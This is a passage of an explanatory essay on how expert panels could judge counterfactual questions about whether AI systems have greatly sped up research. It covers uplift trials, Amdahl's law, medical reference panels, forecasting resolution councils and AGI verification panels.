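# Expert panels as judges of whether an AI system has transformed research, when no experiment can decide

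## What is the panel asked to judge, and why can no experiment settle it?

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a stated date and a rule for deciding the answer, such as whether a country's unemployment rate will exceed 8% in June 2028 according to its statistics office. The official decision is called the question's resolution, and the organisers score every forecast against it. Usually somebody looks up a figure to resolve the question. When there is no figure to look up, a panel of experts decides, and their decision is called a panel verdict. Some of these questions are about AI and science, such as whether a particular AI system has greatly sped up research in some field. The experts look at records of how fast research went before and after the system arrived, then give their judgement.

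A much smaller case shows the difficulty. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 wants to predict progress in AI and picks as a milestone a program that plays the board game Othello better than any human after learning only from games against itself. The forecaster expects this by 2020. By then the technology very plausibly suffices, since the design of AlphaZero, which mastered other board games through self-play, ought to work for Othello too. But suppose nobody has bothered to build the Othello player. Read literally, the forecast is wrong, so the forecaster loses points for what engineers chose to work on, despite having understood the technology. Forecasters who expect this will focus on guessing who will take up which project, which is less interesting than the progress in AI that the question was meant to measure.

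One way to fix this fault is to ask instead whether someone using the technology of 2020, on a stated budget, would succeed with more than 95% confidence. The forecaster then gets credit for being right, but someone has to judge how an experiment that nobody ran would have gone. The obvious candidates are people who know the field.

### The speed-up factor

Othello is a mild case, because anyone who doubts the experts can still build the program and watch it play. No one can run a similar test for a question about the pace of research, because it would require observing the same field over the same years without the system. The quantity that the panel has to judge depends on this counterfactual.

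Research pace means the amount of research progress per unit of time, on some stated measure such as problems solved per year. The speed-up factor is then

speed-up factor = (research pace with the system) / (pace there would have been without it, over the same period).

An effect counts as transformative if the factor exceeds a threshold, such as two or ten, that the question's writers set in advance. The factor is a fraction, and only its numerator can be observed.

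Suppose a field solved 10 open problems in the two years before an AI system arrived and 30 in the two years after. The system tripled the field's output only if the field would have solved 10 problems in the later period without it. If new money and more students would have raised the count to 20 anyway, the factor is 1.5, and the verdict under a threshold of two is "no". If a funding cut would have lowered the count to 5, the factor is six. The record is the same in all these cases, so panel members can agree on every entry in it and still reach opposite verdicts, because they disagree about how many problems the field would have solved without the system.

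Studies often report time saved instead of a speed-up factor, and the conversion is easy to get wrong. A task that takes 18% less time has a speed-up factor of 1/0.82, or about 1.2. A factor of two means 50% less time, and a factor of ten means 90% less.

### The trial that would decide it

In principle, a randomised trial could estimate what research groups would have produced without the system. An organiser would recruit, say, 200 groups in one field, of similar size, funding and past output, and randomly choose 100 to get the system. The others would work without it. After about five years, judges who did not know which groups had the system would compare what the two halves had produced.

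The logic is the same as in a medical trial. Each group has two possible outputs, one with the system and one without, and nobody sees both. If chance alone decides who gets the system, the average output of the untreated groups is a fair estimate of what the treated groups would have produced without it. This holds only if the treatment is one definite thing, the untreated groups go without it, and what one group receives does not affect another group's output.

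All of these assumptions are hard to meet even in much smaller trials. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had measured how access to a language model changes human performance. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one randomised, with a median of 110 participants. The sample leans heavily towards American academics and includes only one person from an AI company, so it is a poor guide to what companies know privately. The paper is still the most useful list available of what goes wrong in such trials, and most of the problems it lists get worse when the participants are whole research groups and the trial lasts for years.

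A trial that gives the system to some research groups and not others can understate its effect, because results spread between groups. Groups publish, give talks, release code and hire each other's staff, so if the treated groups find a better method in the first year, the untreated groups use it in the second. If the system triples the pace of the groups that have it, and borrowed results double the pace of those that do not, the trial shows a ratio of 1.5, below a threshold of two, although the true factor for the treated groups is three. A trial can also overstate the effect. When two groups race for one discovery, the faster takes the credit and the slower has nothing to publish, so the gap between them looks very large even if the world got the discovery only a few weeks earlier.

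It is also hard to keep the untreated groups untreated. Doctors can lock up an experimental drug, but anyone can open a language model in a browser, and Paskov and colleagues list this easy access among the problems specific to trials of such models. It is also unclear what "without AI" should mean when everyday software includes AI features. An untreated group might have no AI at all, though no one in the field now works that way, or it might have last year's tools. These counterfactuals give different factors, and each panel member has to choose one if the question doesn't specify it.

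Developers update their models, change the safety filters and adjust the settings, sometimes in the middle of a study. Researchers can freeze one version for the length of the trial, and some of the people whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend it. Over a five-year trial, though, the frozen version goes out of date, and the result describes a system that nobody uses any more. If researchers don't freeze the version, the treatment changes during the trial, and they can't attribute the result to any one system.

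The trial has to last for years because research takes years and people need time to learn what a new tool is good for. One interviewee complained that studies mix up how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would use it after some years of practice. A short trial can measure only how well people use it today, and a trial long enough to measure practiced use may well finish after the question has to be resolved.

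Experiments are also limited by sample size, because many of the questions people care about concern a single laboratory or field. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, covers one company, and there is no second Anthropic to serve as the control. Even a handful of laboratories does not help much. With four laboratories, two of them treated, there are six possible assignments, so if the treatment had no effect, both treated laboratories would still come out ahead of both untreated ones one time in six by chance. With six laboratories, three of them treated, the chance of an equally perfect separation is one in twenty. That trial would also require six competitors to let random assignment decide whether they may use their best tool.

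### Developers who would not work without AI

Whether people would accept the result of a coin toss has now become a practical question. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lost confidence in its second trial of AI coding tools. Its trial in early 2025 had found that the tools slowed experienced programmers down, and METR ran the second to find out whether that was still true.

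In METR's (2026) new trial, which began in August 2025, 57 experienced open-source developers, 10 of them from the earlier trial, worked on their own projects for $50 an hour. Developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The data cover more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the trial does not rule out that AI had no effect on either group's speed.

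METR's main objection to these figures is that they leave out some developers and tasks. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. The trial never recorded that tenfold speed-up, though a judgment about transformative effects depends on such cases.

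A hypothetical developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours by hand. AI makes six of them 1.2 times faster and the other four ten times faster. The whole list takes 100 hours without AI and 54 with it, a speedup of about 1.85 times. If the developer keeps the four tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the remaining six take 60 hours without AI and 50 with it, so the measured speedup is only 1.2 times even though every measurement is correct.

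Lower pay probably made this worse, since the first trial had paid $150 an hour. Time had also become hard to measure, because developers did unrelated work while they waited for an AI agent and could not easily say how many hours the original task had taken. METR considered some further problems less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others said that the quality of the work differed between the two conditions, or that they now chose different kinds of tasks because agents were good at them.

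METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. The direction seems right, given which developers declined to take part, but the size of the speedup is very uncertain, and METR itself calls the data very weak evidence on that point. Its case for the direction also rests partly on what developers said in conversations and surveys, so the experiment still relies on the judgement it was meant to replace. Such experiments will also get harder to run as AI tools become more useful, because fewer people will agree to give them up, so a system with a transformative effect would be the hardest to test this way.

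### Comparing one AI system with another

Several fixes are possible, but each has a drawback. METR could pay more and run shorter, more intense experiments. It could assign developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. That would remove much of the incentive to hold tasks back, but even more developers would refuse to join, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect of a given size. METR could also give everyone the same task. METR (2026) still described an accurate experiment on researchers with and without AI as very difficult to run in July 2026.

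Two proposals drop the unaided control group. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests estimating how long a fixed set of tasks would take an unaided person, then timing programmers as they do the tasks with the latest tools. Fifty tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 for every new model, and perhaps ten times that with experts in a specialised field. Replacing the control group with an estimate keeps the cost down, but it makes the unaided baseline a matter of opinion again. *Cyborg evals* keeps a real comparison, but between people who use the current model and people who use the next one. Participants have no reason to refuse, because none of them has to work without AI.

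METR tried a version of this in the autumn of 2026, in a pilot that *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data.) People with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours, which is a speed-up of 1.8 (8 divided by 4.4).

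The design avoids the problems of refusals and withheld tasks, because everybody gets a good model and nobody chooses the work. It also suits the question of whether a new model is better than the last one for people who already use AI. But the pilot is weak evidence on a transformative effect, because it used only one task, and that task suits AI unusually well, since participants can quickly tell whether a script runs faster. METR published the pilot as a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its full posts and that may not reflect the organisation's view.

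The baseline matters even more, because the factor of 1.8 is relative to Opus 4.6, not to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had made people twice as fast at this job, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as they were unaided, provided that the two ratios multiply. If Opus 4.6 had slowed them down, the total would be below 1.8. The pilot had no unaided group, so we can't tell which is true. Somebody could run a series of such trials, each comparing a model with its predecessor, but the first would need a group working without AI, and people now refuse to take part in that kind of trial.

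### From a task to a field

Even if a trial proved that a system makes some research task ten times faster, a panel would still be far from knowing how fast the field is moving. Research involves many kinds of work, and the system does not help equally with all of them.

The arithmetic is short. Let a piece of research take one unit of time without the system, and let a share *f* of that time go on work that the system speeds up *s* times. That part now takes *f/s*. The rest still takes 1 − *f*. The speed-up of the whole is the old time divided by the new:

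speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If half of the work is done ten times faster, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original, so the whole goes about 1.8 times faster. (The match with the figure from METR's pilot is a coincidence.) Improving the system further hardly helps, because even if the sped-up half took no time at all, the other half would remain, and the whole would go only twice as fast.

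| Share of the work that the system speeds up | That work goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

The threshold in the question therefore matters a good deal. A system that speeds up tasks tenfold has to reach about 56% of the work to double the overall pace of research. To multiply the pace by ten, it has to speed up at least 90% of the work, even if it does that part instantly. A panel member who has watched an agent finish a week's programming in an afternoon has learned something about the speed-up, *s*, but very little about *f*, the share of the work that is sped up.

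Real research has more than two parts, but the overall speed-up is still the inverse of a sum, in which each share of the work is divided by its own speed-up. If 40% of the work goes ten times faster, 30% twice as fast and 30% no faster, the whole speeds up about 2.0 times. An average of the speed-ups, weighted by share, would give 4.9. This difference matters because the unevenness is large in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the company's own estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without help: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These are success rates, not speeds, so they can't go straight into the formula, but they suggest that a single value of *s* would not describe "research" accurately.

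A weakness of the formula is that it holds the mix of work fixed, but when programming takes less effort, researchers do more of it, including work they would never have bothered with before. METR therefore distinguishes between the speed-up on the tasks people used to do, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work, and it warns that these can differ substantially. A researcher who now makes forty charts where she used to make four has become much faster at making charts, but she has not necessarily discovered much more.

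Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much coding agents increase research output from the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But if the code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he considers implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. That condition may well not hold, since AI tools could easily make code longer without making it do more. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, with which others at METR disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did. His attempt is serious, and it shows that turning a count of merged code into a speed-up factor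 requires large assumptions, even for a single company.

A trial's result may also not hold outside the setting where it was measured. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses METR's early-2025 trial, assuming that the true effect varies between populations as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. If so, repeated trials could plausibly show anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more, even with the same AI tools. The assumption comes from other fields and may be too pessimistic for programmers. Still, a panel would have no sound basis for applying the figure from one trial in open-source software to chemistry.

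A trial of individual researchers cannot measure some of the effects that determine how fast a whole field moves. Groups queue for the same computers and instruments. Experiments on cells or patients cannot run faster than the cells grow or the patients respond. If twenty groups each finish the same analysis in half the time, the field has the analysis sooner, but it does not have twenty new results. And a laboratory that sees programming speed up can move staff and money to whatever is now slowest, which raises the total above what the formula gives for the old division of labour. A panel has to weigh these effects for the whole field by comparing the field's records with the panel members' best guess at how the same years would have gone without AI.

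## Where have expert panels stood in for a missing test?

To measure how accurate a new diagnostic test is, researchers have to know which patients really have the disease. For many conditions, such as dementia or heart failure, no single test can establish that without error, so researchers often give a group of clinicians everything known about each patient and treat the group's diagnosis as the truth. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies that did this.

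### Panels that diagnose patients

Most of the panels were small. Of the 63 studies that reported a number of members, 29 used two people and 18 used three, and the largest panel had nine. Bertens and colleagues consider this low, since researchers convene a panel because the diagnosis is not straightforward. Members nearly always worked from paper summaries, and they received raw material such as the original scans in only nine studies. In 21 studies they also learned what happened to the patient later, which helps because a disease that is ambiguous at first may become obvious months later.

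The rules for reaching a diagnosis varied a lot. In 51 studies the panel met and talked until it agreed, and in 17 it tallied separate judgements. *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* has unusually clear rules. Three physicians each gave every patient one of four labels: bacterial, viral, no infection or indeterminate. They worked without seeing each other's labels, and a label stood if at least two of them chose it. Patients with both kinds of infection counted as bacterial, because doctors treat them the same way as patients with only a bacterial infection. A panel on research pace would need similar conventions, for example for a discovery owed equally to an AI system and a new telescope.

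The three physicians also didn't see the result of the new test. If they had, they might have relied on it, and the researchers would then have found that the test agreed with a diagnosis it had helped to produce. Bertens and colleagues call this incorporation bias. Of the 53 studies that reported whether they withheld results from the panel, 32 withheld at least one, and in 23 of these it was the result of the test under study. But a panel with less information makes more mistakes. Two studies dealt with this by asking for the diagnosis twice, first without the new test's result and then with it, to show how much the result changed the diagnosis.

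A panel on AI and research faces a similar bias. Members who have read the developer's claims about a system may count those claims as evidence of the speed-up they are supposed to detect independently. Blinding the panel is much harder here, since everyone in a field knows roughly when its researchers started using the system.

It is difficult to say how often these medical panels are right. Only 27 of the 81 studies reported on whether the panel would reach the same diagnosis again, and 17 gave a figure, either a percentage of agreement or kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. Ten studies compared the panel's diagnosis with one from another method, such as following the patients over time. Bertens and colleagues found that 67 of the 81 left out key information about how the panel worked, and that reporting did not improve over the years. *The LEADING guideline* has since proposed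 reporting standards for expert panels and two related methods. A panel's errors directly affect a study's results. If the panel misdiagnoses 10% of patients, even a perfect test will seem to be wrong about them.

Two alternatives leave less to discretion than a panel does. Researchers can fix a rule in advance that combines several results, such as "infected if either the culture or the genetic test is positive". They can also fit a latent class model, which treats the true diagnosis as unobserved and estimates its probability from the pattern of test results. The fixed rule is transparent and treats every patient alike, but it can use only a few kinds of evidence. Doctors find the model's probabilities hard to interpret. A panel can read each result in light of the others, but its judgement is more subjective. People who write forecasting questions face a similar choice. They could avoid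 needing a panel by declaring an effect transformative if three of five listed measures double, but that rule would make no allowance for a large grant programme that started in the same year.

Two differences between medical panels and panels on AI systems weaken the medical precedent. The panel in the median medical study judged 153 patients, so researchers could have measured its consistency, though few did. A panel on an AI system usually has only one case to judge. The medical panels were also judging whether a disease was present, which is a fact about the patient, while a speed-up factor depends on how long the research would have taken without the AI system, which no one can observe.

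### What would have happened without the energy programmes?

A committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had to judge a counterfactual. The council's *Executive Summary* explains that a House appropriations subcommittee wanted an evaluation of the benefits of the Department of Energy's research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels since 1978. The council's committee looked for an established method but, according to the National Academies, found none that was appropriate and comprehensive, so it designed its own.

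The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) concluded that the programmes had produced significant economic, environmental and national security benefits, as well as useful knowledge and technologies that might prove valuable under other conditions. The International Information Programs' *National Research Council Survey on U.S. Energy Efficiency Programs* (2001), a government news summary, reports that 17 efficiency programmes and 22 fossil fuel programmes together cost $13 billion and brought $40 billion in economic benefits.

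To quantify the benefits, the committee had to decide how the technologies would have fared without the department. It appears to have used a five-year rule, which Grist's *Get rich quick* describes in a first-person account. The analysts assumed that the department's involvement had brought each technology to market five years earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. The account calls this conservative, which is true compared with crediting the department for every year the technology is in use. But the rule is generous if a company was about to launch the same product anyway.

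On a rough calculation, the committee could be wrong about the five-year delay by a couple of years and still be right that the research was worth the money. If the whole $40 billion depends on the five-year rule and the technologies bring the same benefit every year, each year of earlier arrival is worth $8 billion. The programmes then recover their $13 billion cost if they brought the technologies forward by at least about 1.6 years. Physics Today's *Energy Research Report* (2001) puts the spending at $22.3 billion, perhaps because that figure covers more than the programmes in the committee's sample. With that figure, the break-even point is about 2.8 years. The size of the benefit is much less certain. It would be $16 billion with a delay of two years and $80 billion with ten.

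The calculation uses a single number for every technology, so it doesn't distinguish one that would have arrived the next year from one that would never have arrived. It also leaves out any research that companies dropped because the government was paying for the same thing.

A panel cannot turn a delay in years into a speed-up factor without knowing how long the work took. If a technology took ten years with the programme and would have taken fifteen without it, the factor is 1.5. If it took two years and would have taken seven, the factor is 3.5. A gain of five years at least doubles the pace only if the work took five years or less. The energy committee had plenty of room for error because benefits exceeded costs threefold, but a panel that has to say whether a speed-up factor is above or below two may not.

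### Councils for forecasting questions

Forecasters first proposed a standing panel for AI questions in 2019. The forecasting company Parallel launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical knowledge of AI who would resolve questions for any forecasting project that asked. The council was meant for four kinds of question:

- Counterfactual questions ask how an experiment that nobody ran would have gone, like the question about the Othello player.
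- Similarity questions ask for a comparison of results that researchers did not measure in the same way. An example is whether a program trained on a new version of the video game Dota 2 is as good as an earlier program was on the old version.
- Definition questions ask what a term covers, such as how much help a program may get from its designers before it no longer counts as having learned from scratch.
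- Valuation questions ask for an opinion as such, for instance how plausible a given research agenda will seem to a named evaluator in three years.

A question about research pace is mainly counterfactual, but it also involves some of the other kinds of question. Panel members would have to compare results from different years, agree on what counts as progress and probably decide how much each result is worth.

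The council was to start with at least five members and might grow to twenty or more. Each needed a technical background in AI, at least at the level of a PhD student, and together they were to cover a range of organisations and subfields. They would meet about once a quarter and receive a symbolic fee. Apart from overheads, the organisers expected each member to spend about an hour on a first look at a batch of questions and two hours on settling all of them. Parallel Forecast's form for submitting questions, *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, requires the exact wording that members will see, which forecasters must also know. Parallel might also do some research and prepare a briefing. Three hours seems enough for a question about Othello, but the energy committee's experience suggests that it would be too little for a counterfactual about a whole field.

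Members would decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, without having to give reasons. This is quick, but it can hide what the panel thinks. Suppose a question resolves "yes" only if research pace at least doubled and the AI system caused most of the increase. Members A, B and C think that the pace doubled. Members C, D and E think that the system caused most of whatever increase there was. A majority accepts each half of the claim, but only C accepts both, so the vote is four to one against. Forecasters who saw only the vote would conclude that the panel firmly rejected the claim, when its members disagreed about which half was false.

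The organisers planned a public database of the council's verdicts, but none seems to be on public record, so the council provides no evidence of how well such a panel works. It is still a useful model of how to set one up.

The idea returned in 2023, when Sempere and colleagues wrote *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. Many of the questions resolve according to the best estimate of a "resolution council", whose make-up the list leaves to a separate document. Most ask the council for a number, such as the amount of computation in the largest training run by a given date, or how much the Chinese government will have spent on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. Spending would be hard to estimate even with good records, because the state is so involved in the Chinese economy, and the list leaves that judgement to the council.

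One of these questions comes close to measuring research pace. It concerns how much less computing power researchers need to match the best April 2023 results on a public collection of machine learning benchmarks. If *C*₁ is the amount needed then and *C*₂ the amount needed later, the number of halvings is log₂(*C*₁/*C*₂), so a fall from 8 units to 1 counts as three halvings. The council estimates the average number of halvings across all the benchmarks. That average would show how far methods had improved, but not why. Another question is when progress on a set of benchmarks will first be five times as fast as in 2022. Here too the baseline is an earlier year, so progress could reach that speed because of extra money or staff, without any help from AI.

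Some of the list's questions are about how likely it is that a very large training run will lead to human extinction or a permanent takeover by AI. A council could resolve these, but according to the list this would largely defeat the purpose, because its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. A panel adds information only if its members know more at the resolution date than the forecasters knew when they made their predictions. For a question about research pace they will, because they will have the records of the intervening years.

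### Panels on artificial general intelligence

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the essay that accompanies the 2023 list, mentions at least five working definitions of human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is roughly as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Question writers can work hard on an exact definition or accept that forecasters will interpret the term differently. Two recent arrangements have experts decide whether AGI exists, one to score forecasts and the other to settle a contract.

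The first example is a question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. The question is whether more than 50% of LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

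Someone could in principle test all of this by comparing the system with professionals in one occupation after another, but that would be very expensive, so a panel judges instead. Because this test is possible, the panel should find it easier to reach a verdict here than on a speed-up factor, at least if the system is far above or far below the threshold.

The median expert and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a top record in past forecasting tournaments) each give an 80% chance that a majority will agree. If a majority does agree, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. An expert who held both median expert views would put the chance of a majority by 2050 at about 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

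The decision rule is simple, but the panel may no longer exist when the time comes to apply it. The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP as a three-year survey (*Introducing LEAP*), and the median date is more than two decades away. Somebody would have to keep the panel going or choose a new one, and whoever chooses the panellists will influence the answer. The published question also doesn't specify how the panellists will be polled. Such details can cause trouble, and the institute has already had to correct its account of another LEAP question, in which panellists forecast which scenario the panel would later choose.

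In the second arrangement, large sums depended on the panel. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by the company (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI did not name the panelists, define AGI or give a voting rule in the announcement. The panel also could not act first, since it had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI.

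OpenAI and Microsoft had tried other ways of deciding whether AGI had been achieved. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts with their 2019 partnership, which covered "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract. According to press reports that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement instead tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. An accountant could check that figure, but it has little to do with general intelligence. The expert panel was a third solution, closer to what people mean by AGI, though its verdict would be harder to predict.

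The panel lasted about six months in its original role. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. They are very likely right about the payments and the exclusive licence. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the panel or the rights to research methods, so the panel could still have a small role under the unpublished contract. There is no sign that it ever gave a verdict.

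Microsoft said the new terms offered greater predictability. The companies had several other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so the change does not show that they had lost faith in expert panels. Still, they chose to have the payments end on a set date rather than depend on a panel's verdict.

| Panel | Who sits on it | What members see | What they decide | Rule | Verdicts |
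|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic panels | Usually two or three clinicians | Summaries of test results, sometimes later follow-up | Whether a patient has a disease | Discussion, or a majority of separate judgements | Yes, for thousands of patients |
| US energy committee, 2001 | A National Research Council committee | The record of 39 research programmes | Benefits compared with a world without the programmes | Its own framework, apparently with a five-year delay | Yes |
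| Resolution Council, 2019 | At least five people with a technical background in AI | A briefing from the organisers | Four kinds of question about AI | Majority vote, no reasons needed | None known |
| Council in the 2023 list | Left to a separate document | Not specified in the list | Mostly quantities | Best estimate | None known |
| LEAP question on AGI, 2026 | LEAP panellists | Not specified | Whether AGI exists, on a fixed definition | More than 50% agree | Not yet due |
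| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2025 | Independent experts, not named | Not published | Whether OpenAI's declaration of AGI is correct | Not published | None known |

### The METR pilot and effective compute

The forecasting panel whose task is closest to judging a speed-up has been described but not convened. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters on whether AI systems that do AI research would greatly accelerate progress in AI. The experts had previously done technical AI research or forecast AI progress. Only one held a doctorate in computer science, and METR does not consider the group representative of AI experts in general.

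The survey measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power that goes into a model with the quality of the methods. The increase from an older, weaker model to a newer, stronger one is the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the older model's computing power to match the newer model using the older algorithms. This assumes a team had about three months to adapt those algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4.

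Participants then estimated how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. METR calls this a threefold acceleration, because a year's worth of progress would take four months. The yearly growth factor would rise by much more than three. If effective compute had grown by a factor of *g* each year, it would have to grow by *g*³ each year to match six years of growth in two. For example, a yearly growth factor of 4 would have to rise to 64.

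To apply the definition, somebody has to decide when two models perform equally well. Researchers have often used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but it misses improvements from later training, such as training models to reason at length. No single benchmark works across such a wide range of ability either. METR therefore leaves the comparison to a theoretical panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value.

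Even if the panel agreed on the models' value, it would still struggle to estimate how much computing power the old algorithms would have needed. Nobody is likely to train an outdated kind of model on thousands of times more computing power just to resolve a forecasting question. So the measure itself depends on a counterfactual, apart from the question of what caused the progress.

Like the benchmark question in the 2023 list, METR's question takes an earlier period as its baseline, so extra investment alone could produce a "yes". The comparison can also miss a real speed-up. Suppose investment ran short and progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI's help. If AI instead raised progress to one and a half times the old pace, the speed-up factor would be 1.5/0.5, or three, but the answer to METR's question would be "no". METR notes that even the current pace may require an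 unsustainable level of investment.

The experts gave a median probability of 20% for the threefold acceleration, and the superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much and that improvements to models after their initial training were most likely to speed up. METR then asked for the probability if evaluations showed AI systems doing better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%.

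METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. It would, but almost entirely by moving the superforecasters, whose median rises from 8% to 18% while the experts' rises from 20% to 20.5%. An expert who moves that little either expects the result anyway or doesn't think it has much to do with the acceleration. A superforecaster who held both median views could give the result at most about a 44% chance (0.08/0.18), because the overall probability of the acceleration can't be lower than the probability of the result multiplied by the probability of the acceleration given that result. These inferences hold for a single consistent person, and the medians of 8 and 10 people may not match anyone's actual views.

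Participants thought they would learn little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, since many expected such scores by 2027 anyway. METR also asked about extreme events in society, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year. For all four events, the experts' median forecasts were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR treats all of these results as only suggestive. Some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently, and their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

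In one of the survey's conditions, METR asked how likely the acceleration would be if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts thought this would make it more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The panel's agreement raised the experts' probability far more than the month-long projects did, but replacing researchers is also a greater achievement than beating them at such projects. The pilot doesn't show how much of the difference came from the experts' trust in a panel and how much from the importance of what the panel would be agreeing on.

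## What do records of research pace measure?

Most sciences have no agreed unit of progress, so a panel has to judge research pace by substitutes, such as counts of papers, the time a field takes to reach a milestone, benchmark scores, output per researcher, or experts' ratings of past discoveries. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR notes that physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge each other's work qualitatively. Where a single number does exist, it usually measures progress on a problem whose answers are easy to check. Developers can also train AI systems most easily on such problems, so the best records probably come from the fields where AI helps most. A panel that generalizes from those records to the rest of science will tend to overestimate the speed-up.

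### Papers and code

Mathematicians posted 377 papers on combinatorics to the preprint server arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. METR considers this count a useful starting point but not an index of discoveries. The count rises without any progress if AI makes papers quicker to write or if authors split one result into two papers.

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked at what arXiv papers contain. They don't seem to have more figures, tables or theorems than before, and theorems in mathematics papers have not had fewer errors since 2022. The number of papers grew fastest in AI, where mentions of language models rose steeply. Output per author has also increased since November 2022, but mostly because teams got larger. If ten people who each wrote one paper alone now write ten papers in pairs, each person is an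 author of two papers, so output per author doubles even though the field produces no more papers. Brand's analysis dates from June, so it misses the latest part of the rise in combinatorics.

Counts of code have a similar problem, and there are good data on its size. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Adopting all three raised commits (saved batches of related changes) by 180%, but projects by 50% and releases of finished software by only 30%.

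By these estimates, output was 17.3 times the earlier level in lines of code, 2.8 times in commits and 1.3 times in releases. A panel that accepted them and required at least a doubling would answer "yes" if it looked at commits and "no" if it looked at releases.

Demirer and colleagues think that the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and manage the release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it, *X*, with human effort, *H*. With equal weights, which are chosen here for illustration, the stage's output is

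Y = (0.5·X^ρ + 0.5·H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

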